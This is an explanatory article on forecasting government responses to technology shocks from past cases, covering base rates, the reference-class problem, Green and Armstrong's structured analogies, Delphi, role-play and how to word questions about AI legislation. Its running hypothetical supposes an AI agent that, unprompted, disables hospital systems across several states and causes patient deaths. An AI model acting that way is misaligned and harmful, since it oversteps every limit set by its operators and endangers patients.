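# Forecasting government responses to technology shocks from past cases adjusted by experts

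## What it means to forecast a government's response from past cases

Forecasting a government's response from past cases means using what officials did after similar technological failures to estimate what they will do after a new one. A forecaster collects those cases, counts how often governments opened an inquiry, issued an order or passed a law, and then asks experts whether the new case differs in ways that should change the estimate. The approach draws on research into forecasting by analogy, base rates, expert judgment, and how policy changes after disasters.

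Government responses to serious AI failures are hard to forecast from past cases. Suppose an AI system run by a large company breaks into the computers of a dozen hospitals and disables them for a week. An insurer, or a ministry in a neighbouring country, wants to know whether the national legislature will pass an AI safety law within two years. A statistician can't fit a model to this question because there is no long series of AI disasters and resulting laws. But the history of other technologies includes many explosions, poisonings, crashes and computer break-ins, and a forecaster can check whether governments responded to each one.

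### The basic terms

The hospital attack is an example of a technology shock, a sudden, publicly visible failure or misuse of a technology that pressures governments to respond. A government response is any official act that follows the shock, such as an inquiry, an agency order, a statute or a treaty. The target is the new situation whose outcome the forecaster wants to know. In this case, it is the attack together with the open question about the law.

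An analogy is a past case similar enough to the target for its outcome to be informative. An earlier computer virus that shut down hospitals might be one. A reference class is a set of past cases from which the forecaster counts a frequency, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. If the forecaster finds 20 earlier shocks, and legislatures passed a law within two years after 5 of them, the base rate is 5/20, or 25%. (The figures in the hospital example are imaginary.)

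Starting from that 25% is taking the outside view, while the inside view starts from the particulars of the case, such as a committee chair who has already drafted a bill, an election six months away, or a company with friends in the cabinet. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the two views with Amos Tversky, wants forecasters to use both, starting with the outside view. In *Beware the ‘inside view’* he imagines having to guess a woman's height when all he knows is that she lives in New York City. His best guess is the average for women there. If he then learns that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, he should adjust his guess upward from that average.

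Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. A forecaster who gives forty events a 25% chance each is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. Calibration cannot be judged from a single forecast. If the legislature passes the AI law, a forecast of 25% may still have been a good one. This makes calibration hard to assess in a field where large shocks are rare and each forecaster collects only a handful of results.

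### The curriculum project

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the standard illustration of the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which argues more broadly that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The story involves a ministry, but it isn't about governments reacting to disasters. The web post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reprints the passage.

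In 1976 Kahneman was on a team designing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team would need to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's specialist in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to say how much longer they had taken from the same stage. The specialist answered that about 40% of them had eventually given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. When asked how the present team compared with those others, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later. Kahneman says the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the textbook.

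The specialist's own first-round estimate was also well within the optimistic range. He knew the relevant history but did not use it until somebody asked him about other teams. An expert consulted on technology regulation may likewise know a dozen precedents and still forecast from this week's news.

The story also includes a vague adjustment. Kahneman and Lovallo describe the specialist's figures as implying an even chance of failure, while Kahneman's later version stays at 40%. The extra ten points may reflect the "slightly below average" rating, or they may only be rounding. Neither account gives a figure for how much being below average should raise the chance of failure.

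Kahneman admits that the story is weak evidence. He calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and relies instead on a general argument that a well-chosen reference class gives the forecaster a rough range and can show when an inside view falls far outside it. This is because a plan lists the steps its makers can foresee, whereas the record of other teams also reflects the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that nobody foresaw. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites some experimental support from a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first had to think of similar tasks were less optimistic, and twice the proportion of them finished within their own estimate. But these people were predicting their own work, where estimates are usually too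 optimistic. Forecasts about legislatures may not err the same way, because a forecaster absorbed in the details of a catastrophe could as easily expect too much of a government as too little.

### One event, many classes

The curriculum specialist had an obvious class to use, "teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch". Usually several classes are plausible, and they give different frequencies. A passenger who wants to know the chance that an aircraft will crash could use the record of all aircraft, of that model, or of that airline over the past ten years. John Venn gave the example in 1876 of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, who belongs both among fifty-year-old men and among people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

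The 20 shocks in the hospital example show how much can hang on it. Say that 12 of them were attacks on computer systems, and that a law followed only 1. The other 8 were physical accidents in young industries, and laws followed 4. The forecaster now has three base rates to choose from:

- all 20 shocks: 5/20, or 25%
- attacks on computer systems: 1/12, or about 8%
- accidents in young industries: 4/8, or 50%

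These counts are all correct, but we cannot determine from them whether an AI system that attacks hospitals is more like a computer virus or an exploding boiler.

Narrowing the class to close matches has limited benefit because it leaves few cases, so a single outcome can shift the base rate a lot. In the class of 8 accidents, one more law would raise the base rate from 50% to 62.5%, whereas in the full set of 20 it would raise the rate by 5 points. The forecaster must therefore trade similarity against sample size, and no formula gives the right balance.

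One proposed solution is to keep only the features that vary with the outcome. Someone valuing a house would count the bathrooms but ignore the owner's eye colour, because prices rise with the number of bathrooms. This works well with thousands of house sales. With only 20 technology shocks, several irrelevant features will match the outcome by chance, and the forecaster needs a theory of why governments act to tell coincidence from cause. People can also pick the class that suits their position. A lobbyist who expects no law can insist on the virus class and a campaigner can insist on the boilers, each quoting an accurate frequency. Choosing the class before counting the outcomes reduces that temptation, as does publishing the results for every plausible class.

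### The precedents that officials reach for

Governments often reason from past cases without a structured method. Green and Armstrong cite a finding that one third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on the first American development aid programme relied on analogies. They argue that people who use analogies casually stop looking once they find one that supports the forecast they already favour. Their example is an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved for Eastport, Maine. The agency's officials relied on the record of Milford Haven, a British port they considered the most comparable site, and looked no further. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude. Green and Armstrong treat the spill as proof that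 the critics were right, but the critics' argument was already sound, because a single site with a short record could not establish safety whether or not a spill followed.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, both of Harvard, collected many such episodes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Donato (2024) summarises their diagnosis in *A Framework for Foresight*. In a crisis, officials immediately debated what the government should do, left key presumptions unexamined, and, if they used history at all, usually relied on a simple parallel from their own memory. Neustadt and May recommend that officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers a precedent, officials should write down its similarities to the present case and its differences, and May thought that fewer than three of each called for more discussion. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect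 and ask what new evidence would change a presumption. The book's example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy's advisers took seriously the comparison between a surprise air strike and Pearl Harbor and dropped weaker parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

These lists would improve most meetings. But the book is weak evidence of how often analogies mislead, because Neustadt and May picked many of their cases as horror stories. Such a collection leaves out decisions in which someone relied on a careless analogy and things turned out fine, and a reference class should correct that omission. Even a precedent that passes the test of likenesses and differences is only one case, so it can't provide a frequency.

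The Vietnam decisions of 1965 show how much can depend on which single case comes to mind. The subtitle of Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) names three: Korea, where the United States had fought in the 1950s; Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost their own war in Vietnam in 1954. Comparing Vietnam to Munich supported standing firm, but comparing it to Dien Bien Phu gave reason to expect that standing firm would end in defeat. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to reach decisions, rather than adding them afterward, and that this helps explain what the US government decided about Vietnam.

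If Khong is right, past cases enter a forecast of government behaviour in two ways. Forecasters use them as evidence of what officials tend to do. Officials use them to decide how to respond, so the precedents they have in mind are one of the causes of the response. A poor analogy can therefore predict the response very well. If ministers are convinced that an AI failure is another Chernobyl, whether they will act on that belief matters more to the forecaster than whether it is correct.

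The American swine flu programme of 1976, described in Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), is the clearest example. In February a federal laboratory identified swine flu in four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. By March the known human outbreak amounted to one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all in that camp. Experts associated the same type of virus with the pandemic of 1918, which had killed some 20 million people worldwide. Nobody at the federal Center for Disease Control knew of a reason to expect a comparably deadly virus, but the Center included the comparison in its press briefing anyway, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. The government then set out to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the injection, and the disease never reappeared.

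A forecaster who had counted only earlier responses would have been wrong here. The United States had done badly at getting vaccine to people in time in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, so the base rate suggested a late and partial response. But the memory of 1918 pushed officials toward an early and broad one, as did embarrassment over 1957 and 1968, after which they had held workshops for years on how to do better. There were other causes too: people under 50 lacked specific antibodies, experts expected a pandemic at about that time, and vaccine makers needed a decision by spring. Governments sometimes respond to a shock by trying not to repeat their last response, and a simple count of past cases will miss that.

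Officials can draw on past cases even when a crisis seems new. Many people in the Carter administration regarded the Iranian hostage crisis as unique, yet its officials drew on a wide range of historical parallels. Such parallels don't always persuade others. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower likening Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal to Hitler's early moves, but Eisenhower declined to back the invasion that followed. Forecasters should therefore consider both which precedents officials cite and which officials have the power to act on them.

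### The task in five steps

In outline, the work goes as follows.

1. **Define.** State the shock and the response so exactly that a stranger could later tell whether the response occurred. "The government will act" is useless. "The legislature will enact a statute imposing safety duties on AI developers within 24 months" will do.
2. **Choose the relevant features.** Decide which similarities between cases matter for the response, and decide it before looking at what governments did.
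3. **Collect and count.** Find the past cases that share those features, including the ones after which nothing happened. These are easy to overlook, because they left no statute behind. The count gives the base rate.
4. **Adjust.** Ask experts how the target differs from the cases in the class and how far the difference should move the number, say from 25% to 35%, with reasons in writing.
5. **Score.** When the deadline passes, compare the forecast with the outcome, and keep the result with others until there are enough to check calibration.

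No standard protocol combines all five steps. Green and Armstrong found no evidence in the literature, as of 2004, on how to structure forecasting with analogies, so they devised a simple procedure, which beat unaided experts in an experiment on eight conflicts. Neustadt and May offer a disciplined way to examine precedents but no way to count them. Theories of policy change are relevant to the second step, but they were not designed to produce probabilities.

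The existing methods also differ on whether experts should set the final forecast. In the simplest version, described in the online chapter *The outside view*, the forecast equals the figure for the reference class, without adjustment. Kahneman would let judgment change that figure. Green and Armstrong trust experts to supply and rate the cases, but use a fixed rule to produce the forecast because they doubt that experts can process complex information reliably. Anyone who combines a count with expert adjustment departs from Green and Armstrong's method, because the fourth step lets experts make a decision that Green and Armstrong deliberately left to the rule.

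## The structured analogies procedure and how accurate it has been

In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies procedure, experts supply past cases and an administrator turns them into a forecast.

### How the procedure works

The administrator starts by describing the target accurately and briefly, with advice from people who have no stake in it or people with opposing biases. Where possible, the description lists the potential outcomes so that everyone answers the same question. The administrator then recruits experts who probably know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five, and more if the answers vary a lot or the forecast is important.

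Each expert first writes down as many analogies as possible without judging how close they are. The expert then notes how each analogy resembles the target and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list closest to how the analogy ended. Leaving the ratings until later makes it harder to stop at the first case that supports a favourite forecast.

In the last step, the administrator applies a rule fixed in advance. Many rules would be reasonable. In their experiment, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy the expert had rated highest as the forecast. If two analogies tied, they used the outcome with more support from the expert's analogies as a whole.

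They print one completed form, which concerns a hostile bid by a telecommunications company called Expander for another called Localville. The expert had more than 20 years' experience in managing conflicts and recalled three analogies, all from personal or family experience:

| Analogy | Expert's comparison with the target | Similarity | Outcome it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Same issue, different industry | 8 | Bid succeeds at about the offer price of $43 a share |
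| Merger of government agencies | Also a takeover, but an ordered one | 4 | Bid succeeds at a much higher price |
| Merger of facilities | Also combined similar operations | 3 | Expander buys only the mobile phone business |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast is that the bid succeeds at about $43. After an hour's work, the expert independently chose the same outcome and saw almost no chance that more time would change the answer. But the three analogies imply three different outcomes, and the forecast depends entirely on the expert's rating of 8 for the bank takeover. Only 1 of the 12 structured analogies forecasts for this bid was right.

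The same rule would apply to the hospital attack. Suppose the possible outcomes range from no official act, through an inquiry and an agency order, to a statute within 24 months. An expert recalls a virus that closed several hospitals and led only to an inquiry (similarity 7), a contaminated medicine that led to a statute (5), and a rail crash that led to another statute (3). The virus has the highest similarity rating, so this expert's forecast is an inquiry and no statute, even though two of the three analogies ended in a statute.

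If four more experts fill in the form and one of them forecasts a statute, the administrator has one forecast of a statute out of five. Green and Armstrong scored each forecast as right or wrong and did not test whether such shares are well calibrated, so their results don't show that one in five means a 20% chance. An insurer who needs a probability still has to get it another way, such as by having experts adjust a base rate.

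### The experiment on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong found one earlier test of a comparable procedure, from 1993, in which forecasts of sales promotions for two products were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. They therefore ran their own experiment on eight real conflicts. Two of these depended on a national government's decision. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand public money, and in the other, two countries massed troops on their border in a quarrel over a dam. The rest were mostly business and employment disputes, such as a takeover, a nurses' pay claim and a threatened strike by professional athletes.

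Experts received a description of each conflict, at most two pages long, with three to six possible outcomes. The researchers disguised the conflicts so that the experts would not remember how they ended, and discarded eight responses from people who recognised them anyway. Five people who knew what had happened then judged which listed outcome was correct.

Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time using unaided judgment and 46% using structured analogies. Green and Armstrong report the same 32% and 46% in the abstract of the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2007. The more detailed figures here come from their 2004 working paper.

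Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two. Accuracy rose from 18% to 57% in the athletes' dispute and from 50% to 92% in the dispute over the dam. Across the other six, the average gain was only about 5 percentage points. The experts made 203 forecasts in all, but forecasts about the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together, and eight conflicts is a small sample. Green and Armstrong calculate a 4% probability that chance alone would produce a gain this large, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. A two-tailed test would roughly double that probability, putting it above the conventional limit of 5%.

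The researchers also did not assign experts to methods at random. Few people returned the longer structured form at first, so most later invitations asked for that one. The researchers argue that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. But people willing to spend longer on a form may also know more, and random assignment would have kept that from biasing the comparison between methods.

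In 44 of the 141 attempts at a structured forecast, the expert could not think of any analogy, and the researchers moved those forecasts into the unaided group. This left the structured group with only people who knew at least one relevant case, and they might have done better under any method. The results give some reason to doubt this explanation. If failing to recall an analogy were a sign of poor forecasting ability, the 44 forecasts should have been less accurate than those of experts who were not asked for analogies, but they were slightly more accurate. Still, the procedure produced nothing in almost a third of attempts, even though the disputes were of familiar kinds, and it may fail more often when an administrator asks about a new technology.

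### Which experts to ask

Knowing several relevant cases seemed to matter more than long experience. When experts recalled a single analogy, 38% of their forecasts were accurate, compared with 56% when they recalled two or more. Forecasts were also more accurate when the analogies came from the expert's own life, or that of someone close, than when they came from third-party accounts (49% against 37%). When experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were accurate. This is Green and Armstrong's most quoted result, but it covers only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

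Experts with five or more years in conflict management improved on chance slightly less than those with less experience. Those who said they knew a lot about similar conflicts also did worse than those who rated their knowledge lower. For the hospital attack, these results would favour asking an official who handled the aftermath of an earlier hospital virus over a professor with thirty years in technology regulation, unless the professor can name several similar cases.

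It is less clear why extra analogies should help, since the rule uses only one of them. A longer list may include a closer match, or it may just be a sign that the expert is well informed. Savio (2010), in *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, a doctoral thesis on how well government schemes achieve their aims, found no link between the number of analogies and accuracy. One of his experts listed three analogies for every scheme and had the largest average error of the five people using the method. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but Green and Armstrong's evidence is not much firmer once the forecasts are divided among eight conflicts.

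Expertise alone improved accuracy very little in the conflict studies. Overcoming Bias' *Elusive Conflict Experts* quotes the abstract of a companion paper from 2007, which compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices on eight conflicts. The unaided experts were confident but did little better than the novices. This is probably not independent confirmation, since the structured analogies experiment also had 106 unaided forecasts. The researchers also told some novices to assume there were 100 similar situations and to give frequencies, but this did not improve accuracy. Unlike looking up real cases, imagining them gives a forecaster no new information.

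### Whether experts should overrule their own analogies

The experts in the conflict experiment also made their own forecasts after describing and rating their analogies. These forecasts were right 42% of the time, better than unaided judgment but slightly worse than the 46% that the rule achieved with the same material. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

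This is the best evidence for keeping the final forecast out of experts' hands, but it rests on 22 forecasts, and Savio's results do not support the practice. He asked five experts to forecast the success of three schemes that paid people to give up old, polluting cars, and compared their forecasts with those produced by the rule. The rule was right 8 times out of 15 and the experts 9 times. In the six cases where they differed, the experts were right three times, the rule was right twice, and both were wrong once. It is therefore still unclear whether an expert who departs from the closest analogy is usually making a mistake or has noticed something important about the new case.

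Green and Armstrong also tested four ways of forecasting from all 210 analogies the experts had rated, instead of only each expert's closest one. One chose the outcome that the most analogies implied, and another weighted that count by similarity. All four were 39% or 40% accurate, compared with 46% for the original rule. They had chosen the original rule before seeing the results, so they can't have picked it for its accuracy.

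This result is not enough to count against base rates, although a simple count of analogies resembles a base rate in weighting every case equally. The experts supplied the analogies from memory, about two per forecast, and nobody searched for cases they had all forgotten. A reference class built by systematic search should be less lopsided. The result does suggest that counting the precedents experts remember is a poor substitute for building such a class.

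### Tests on government schemes

Later researchers tried the method on public policy, though they forecast how many people would take up a scheme rather than what a government would decide. In their modified version, called semi-structured analogies, the experts still recall and rate analogies but then produce the final number themselves.

Savio ran four comparisons of this version with unaided judgment. He divided the average error of the people using analogies by the average error of those without them, so a ratio below 1 means the people using analogies were more accurate. In two groups of students the ratios were 1.01 and 0.99, so analogies made almost no difference. Among officials from the environment directorate of a large EU institution the ratio was 1.22, so analogies made the forecasts worse. Most of these officials specialised in subjects such as nature and biodiversity and struggled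 to recall any relevant scheme. The last comparison used ten well-chosen experts on environmental policy, five for each method, and gave a ratio of 0.93.

That small advantage also varied widely between cases. On two of the three car schemes, the experts with analogies had clearly smaller errors (ratios of 0.62 and 0.80), but on the third their errors were much larger (1.64). In the thesis abstract, Savio concludes that structured analogies are more accurate than unaided judgment. His tables support a weaker claim, that structured analogies may help only people who know the field.

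*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared four forecasting methods, using 55 experts. The experts forecast five numbers for two schemes in an EU country. One scheme paid students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety and funded two months of broadband. The numbers included the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop (actually 87%) and the share of parents who would take the broadband (actually 15%). Percentage error here is the size of the miss divided by the true figure, so a forecast of 30% for the broadband would have an error of 100%.

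| Method | Experts | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 20 | 95.0 |
| Semi-structured analogies | 20 | 87.0 |
| Delphi | 10 | 69.4 |
| Discussion group | 5 | 43.3 |

Nikolopoulos and colleagues report the difference between the first two rows as an improvement of 8.4%. All of it comes from one question, which asked how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. The answer was three and a half weeks, and the less expert people in the unaided group missed by 12 weeks on average, an error large enough to dominate the overall mean. Without that question, the mean error is about 65 for unaided judgment and 72 with analogies. Analogies also did worse among the participants whom the researchers rated as more expert, whose mean error over all five questions was about 59 unaided and 89 with analogies.

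Each group had only eight or nine people, so both the original improvement and its reversal may be due to chance. The method also didn't get a full trial, because participants recalled only about one analogy per scheme, some recalled none, and no rule required them to base their forecasts on the analogies they recalled.

Using analogies did not reduce overconfidence either. The researchers asked experts for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On average across the questions, 36% of the ranges from experts who used analogies contained the outcome, compared with 38% from those who did not. A client should therefore be wary of a narrow range from an expert, even if it comes with a list of precedents.

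### Delphi and group discussion

In the lower half of the table, groups seem to forecast far better than individuals. Delphi is a way of running a group without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. Nikolopoulos and colleagues used two rounds. After the first, participants saw the average, highest and lowest forecasts, with the reasons for the two extremes.

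However, the Delphi experts were already more accurate in the first round, when they used unaided judgment and had not seen anyone else's answers. Their mean error was then about 76, compared with 95 for the unaided group, and feedback lowered it to 69. So most of Delphi's apparent 26-point advantage came from its ten experts being different people from those in the unaided group, and the procedure itself accounts for about 7 points.

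The discussion group has the same difficulty. Five people, all rated as highly expert, met in a restaurant with a facilitator for three hours. They first recalled analogies and made forecasts individually, then discussed their analogies and agreed on a common answer. Their mean individual error was already about 65 before they talked, and the error fell to 43 after the discussion. Averaging their forecasts without any discussion would probably have produced some of that fall, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

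Pooling analogies may still help. The five experts together had three analogies for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme, whereas an expert working alone typically had one. If several analogies help, as Green and Armstrong found, pooling is an easy way to get them. But their experiment showed no gain from collaboration. Experts who discussed a conflict with others were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%, although the collaborators had more experience and spent 50% longer on the task. Green and Armstrong recommend that experts work individually.

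The two results are less contradictory than they look. Green and Armstrong let people collaborate as they liked and did not know how they did it, so the collaboration may have been only a brief, informal chat. The restaurant group had a facilitator and followed a fixed order of work, starting with private forecasts. Face-to-face groups have well-known weaknesses, such as one forceful person dominating, and previous studies of their forecasts had given mixed results. One good result from five people on one evening is little reason to revise that assessment. It does give a reason to have experts write down their analogies alone and then circulate the lists, which takes little effort and keeps the benefit of a wider pool of analogies.

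In a third study, *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked 55 people with some relevant knowledge to forecast how far a disguised European space mission would meet its objectives. Semi-structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment, and this study also found that pooling analogies in groups improved accuracy further. Because all the forecasts concern one mission, they are even weaker evidence than the earlier studies of how the method would do on a different problem.

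Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green, in which structured analogies reduced error by 40% on average across ten comparisons from three studies. That is far more than the 21% in the original experiment or the 8.4% for the two EU schemes, so a 40% improvement is not a safe assumption when forecasting legislation.

### Role-play

For conflicts, simulated interaction has a better record than analogies, and it doesn't need experts. People take the roles of the parties and act out the dispute, and the decision they reach is the forecast. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested the method with university students on the same eight conflicts. The students' simulations were right 62% of the time. Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, were right 31%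 of the time, the same as students who just used their judgment.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Student role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Artists' protest | 17% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| Athletes' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% | 60% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% | 60% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% | 59% |
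| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% | 62% |

Role-play was more accurate than structured analogies in every conflict except the dam, where the two were about equally accurate. Role-play had no real advantage in the two conflicts that depended on a government's decision. When Green combined the simulations of each conflict into a single forecast, seven of the eight forecasts were correct. Few people would have predicted this. He had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, from students to police educators, how accurate they expected each method to be, and their median answers were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for role-play.

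The likely reason is that conflicts develop through moves and countermoves. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* quotes the companion paper on expert forecasts, which argues that the parties act and react too many times for anyone to think the process through realistically. Role-players only have to respond to each move as it comes.

Students would probably struggle to act out the question about the hospital attack, because a legislature has hundreds of members, the question covers two years, and the answer may depend on an election or a budget crisis unrelated to hospitals. Role-play would better suit a narrower question, such as whether the health minister, the regulator and the AI company will agree on a voluntary shutdown in the first week. The forecaster could then use that result as one input to the larger forecast.

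### From conflicts to government responses

None of these experiments scored forecasts of how a regulator or legislature would respond to a disaster. The conflicts mostly had two sides and a decision somebody had to make. The policy studies tested forecasts of how many people would accept money or a free service. After a technology shock, a government can do nothing, and this is often the easiest course. No experiment measured whether experts recall the shocks that led to nothing as readily as the ones that led to famous laws. If they recall those shocks less readily, a rule that relies on their memories will predict too many laws.

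The inventors of structured analogies have applied the method to government action once, in *Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011), but they did not test its accuracy. They looked for historical parallels to warnings about climate change and counted 26 earlier alarms. Of these, 25 had involved calls for government intervention, and governments had imposed regulations in 23 of those 25, a base rate of 92%.

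This figure is unreliable because of how they chose the cases. They had already concluded that the warnings about the climate were the product of an anti-scientific political movement, and then looked for similar movements. By their account, none of the 26 alarms proved correct. A neutral collection would also include warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos. Green reports in *The Global Warming Alarm* that a literature search and a survey of experts had produced 71 proposed analogies, so the result depended heavily on who decided which ones to keep. Gelman (2013), a statistician, called the study an interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles. A reader of his blog who teaches forecasting replied that he uses the study in class to show both how to forecast from analogies and how the choice and presentation of cases could introduce bias.

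Even a neutral search could miss warnings that officials ignored, which would also inflate the figure. The 92% covers regulations in general, whereas the insurer's question about the hospital attack is whether a statute will follow within 24 months, so the figure doesn't answer it.

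## Defining the event and the response to be forecast

Forecasters first replace "How will governments react?" with narrower questions that will have a clear yes or no answer at the deadline.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, includes a standard check in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will Congress get tough on AI?" fails because she would have to ask what "tough" means. Metaculus also tells writers to define their terms, settle edge cases in advance, state the dates in the text, and break a vague question into several testable ones.

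### How much the wording matters

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about AI law in 2025, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, is a good model for defining the response to be forecast. To count, a bill had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements, and go beyond general technology regulation. Executive orders, agency rules under existing law, voluntary guidelines and research funding did not count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

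The answer could reasonably have been yes if the question had asked only whether Congress would pass "an AI law" in 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which prohibits publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. RAND's question writers judged that this law regulates content rather than AI systems.

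Even RAND's careful wording misses one way a bill can become law. It requires the president to sign the bill or Congress to override a veto, but a bill also becomes law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. RAND covered such gaps by letting its team decide according to the spirit of the question. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls questions "misaligned" when their letter diverges from their spirit.

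Two questions about 2026 show how the choice of instrument changes the forecast. In July, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Its wording, copied in Manifold's *Will the US enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, counts any new safety requirement on private developers that depends on a model's general capability, including incident reporting. The market in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* counts only a law that restricts how companies create, train or use language models. The draft bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would make large developers publish safety reports, report accidents and undergo audits. It would probably count on Metaculus but might not count in the market, so a forecaster who borrows a probability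 should first check the question's resolution criteria.

### The running example

In the hypothetical hospital attack, an AI agent run by a US developer disables hospital computer systems in several states for days, and patients die. The forecast question is whether Congress will enact, within 24 months, a statute placing new binding safety duties on the AI industry.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things to specify in a forecast of this kind: the event it is conditional on, the outcome and how severe it must be, the deadline, the geographical scope, and the AI system's causal role. The definition below covers these and adds the details needed for a question about legislation.

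| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Event | Hospitals in at least three US states lose essential computer systems for at least 72 hours, and at least two patients die as a result |
| AI's role | The outage would not have happened without the agent's actions, and nobody told it to attack hospitals |
| Evidence | The developer, a hospital or an independent investigator confirms the agent's role; hospitals or coroners link the deaths to the outage |
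| Jurisdiction | US federal government only |
| Instrument | A bill that becomes law by any constitutional route, alone or inside a larger bill |
| Binding content | At least one new safety duty on AI developers or operators, such as testing, incident reporting or audits, that an agency or court can enforce |
| Start | The day someone first publicly confirms the agent's role |
| Deadline | 24 months after the start |

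The forecast period starts when AI's role is publicly confirmed, because a failure that nobody has traced to AI puts no pressure on Congress to regulate AI. The death threshold is low compared with that of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which requires $1 billion of damage and counts each death as $10 million, or 100 deaths if there are no other losses. A higher threshold would define a more severe shock, which would probably have a different chance of leading to a law.

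The question does not name a particular bill because Congress often moves text from one bill to another. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying that month to put language from four separate bills on AI chip exports into the annual defence bill. A question tied to one of those four bills could resolve "no" even if that bill's whole text became law as part of the defence bill.

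If Congress responds by making hospitals secure their computers, the answer to the forecast question is no, because the duty doesn't fall on AI companies. If it creates a weak federal reporting duty and cancels stricter state laws, the answer is yes, even though AI companies might end up with fewer duties than before. A client who cares about the total burden on companies needs a separate question.

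### A ladder of responses

A statute is only one of the things a government might do. The ladder below runs roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Rung | What would count after the hospital attack |
|---|---|
| Statement or hearing | A cabinet member comments on the attack, or a congressional committee holds a hearing |
| Formal inquiry | An agency, committee or commission opens an investigation |
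| Voluntary agreement | Developers make safety commitments to the government, with no legal penalty for breaking them |
| Agency or executive order | An agency orders the developer to suspend the agent, or the president orders agencies to act |
| Binding rule | An agency adopts a general safety rule for AI developers under existing law |
| Statute | Congress enacts the law defined above |
| Treaty | The United States joins an international agreement with binding duties on AI safety |

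Governments can take the rungs out of order. Lau and colleagues describe a scandal over sales of Nvidia's AI chips in which the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026, while the proposed statutes were still in draft and the company's chief executive was not due to testify to Congress until December. Progress on one rung also doesn't guarantee progress on another. In August 2026 the White House was sharing a voluntary AI security framework with companies, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

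The forecaster should therefore give each rung its own probability. The probabilities need not add up to 100%, since one shock can produce a hearing, an order and a statute. Separate probabilities also make better use of past cases than the structured analogies method, which requires each analogy to point to a single outcome. A disaster that led to an inquiry and then a law can count toward the base rates for both.

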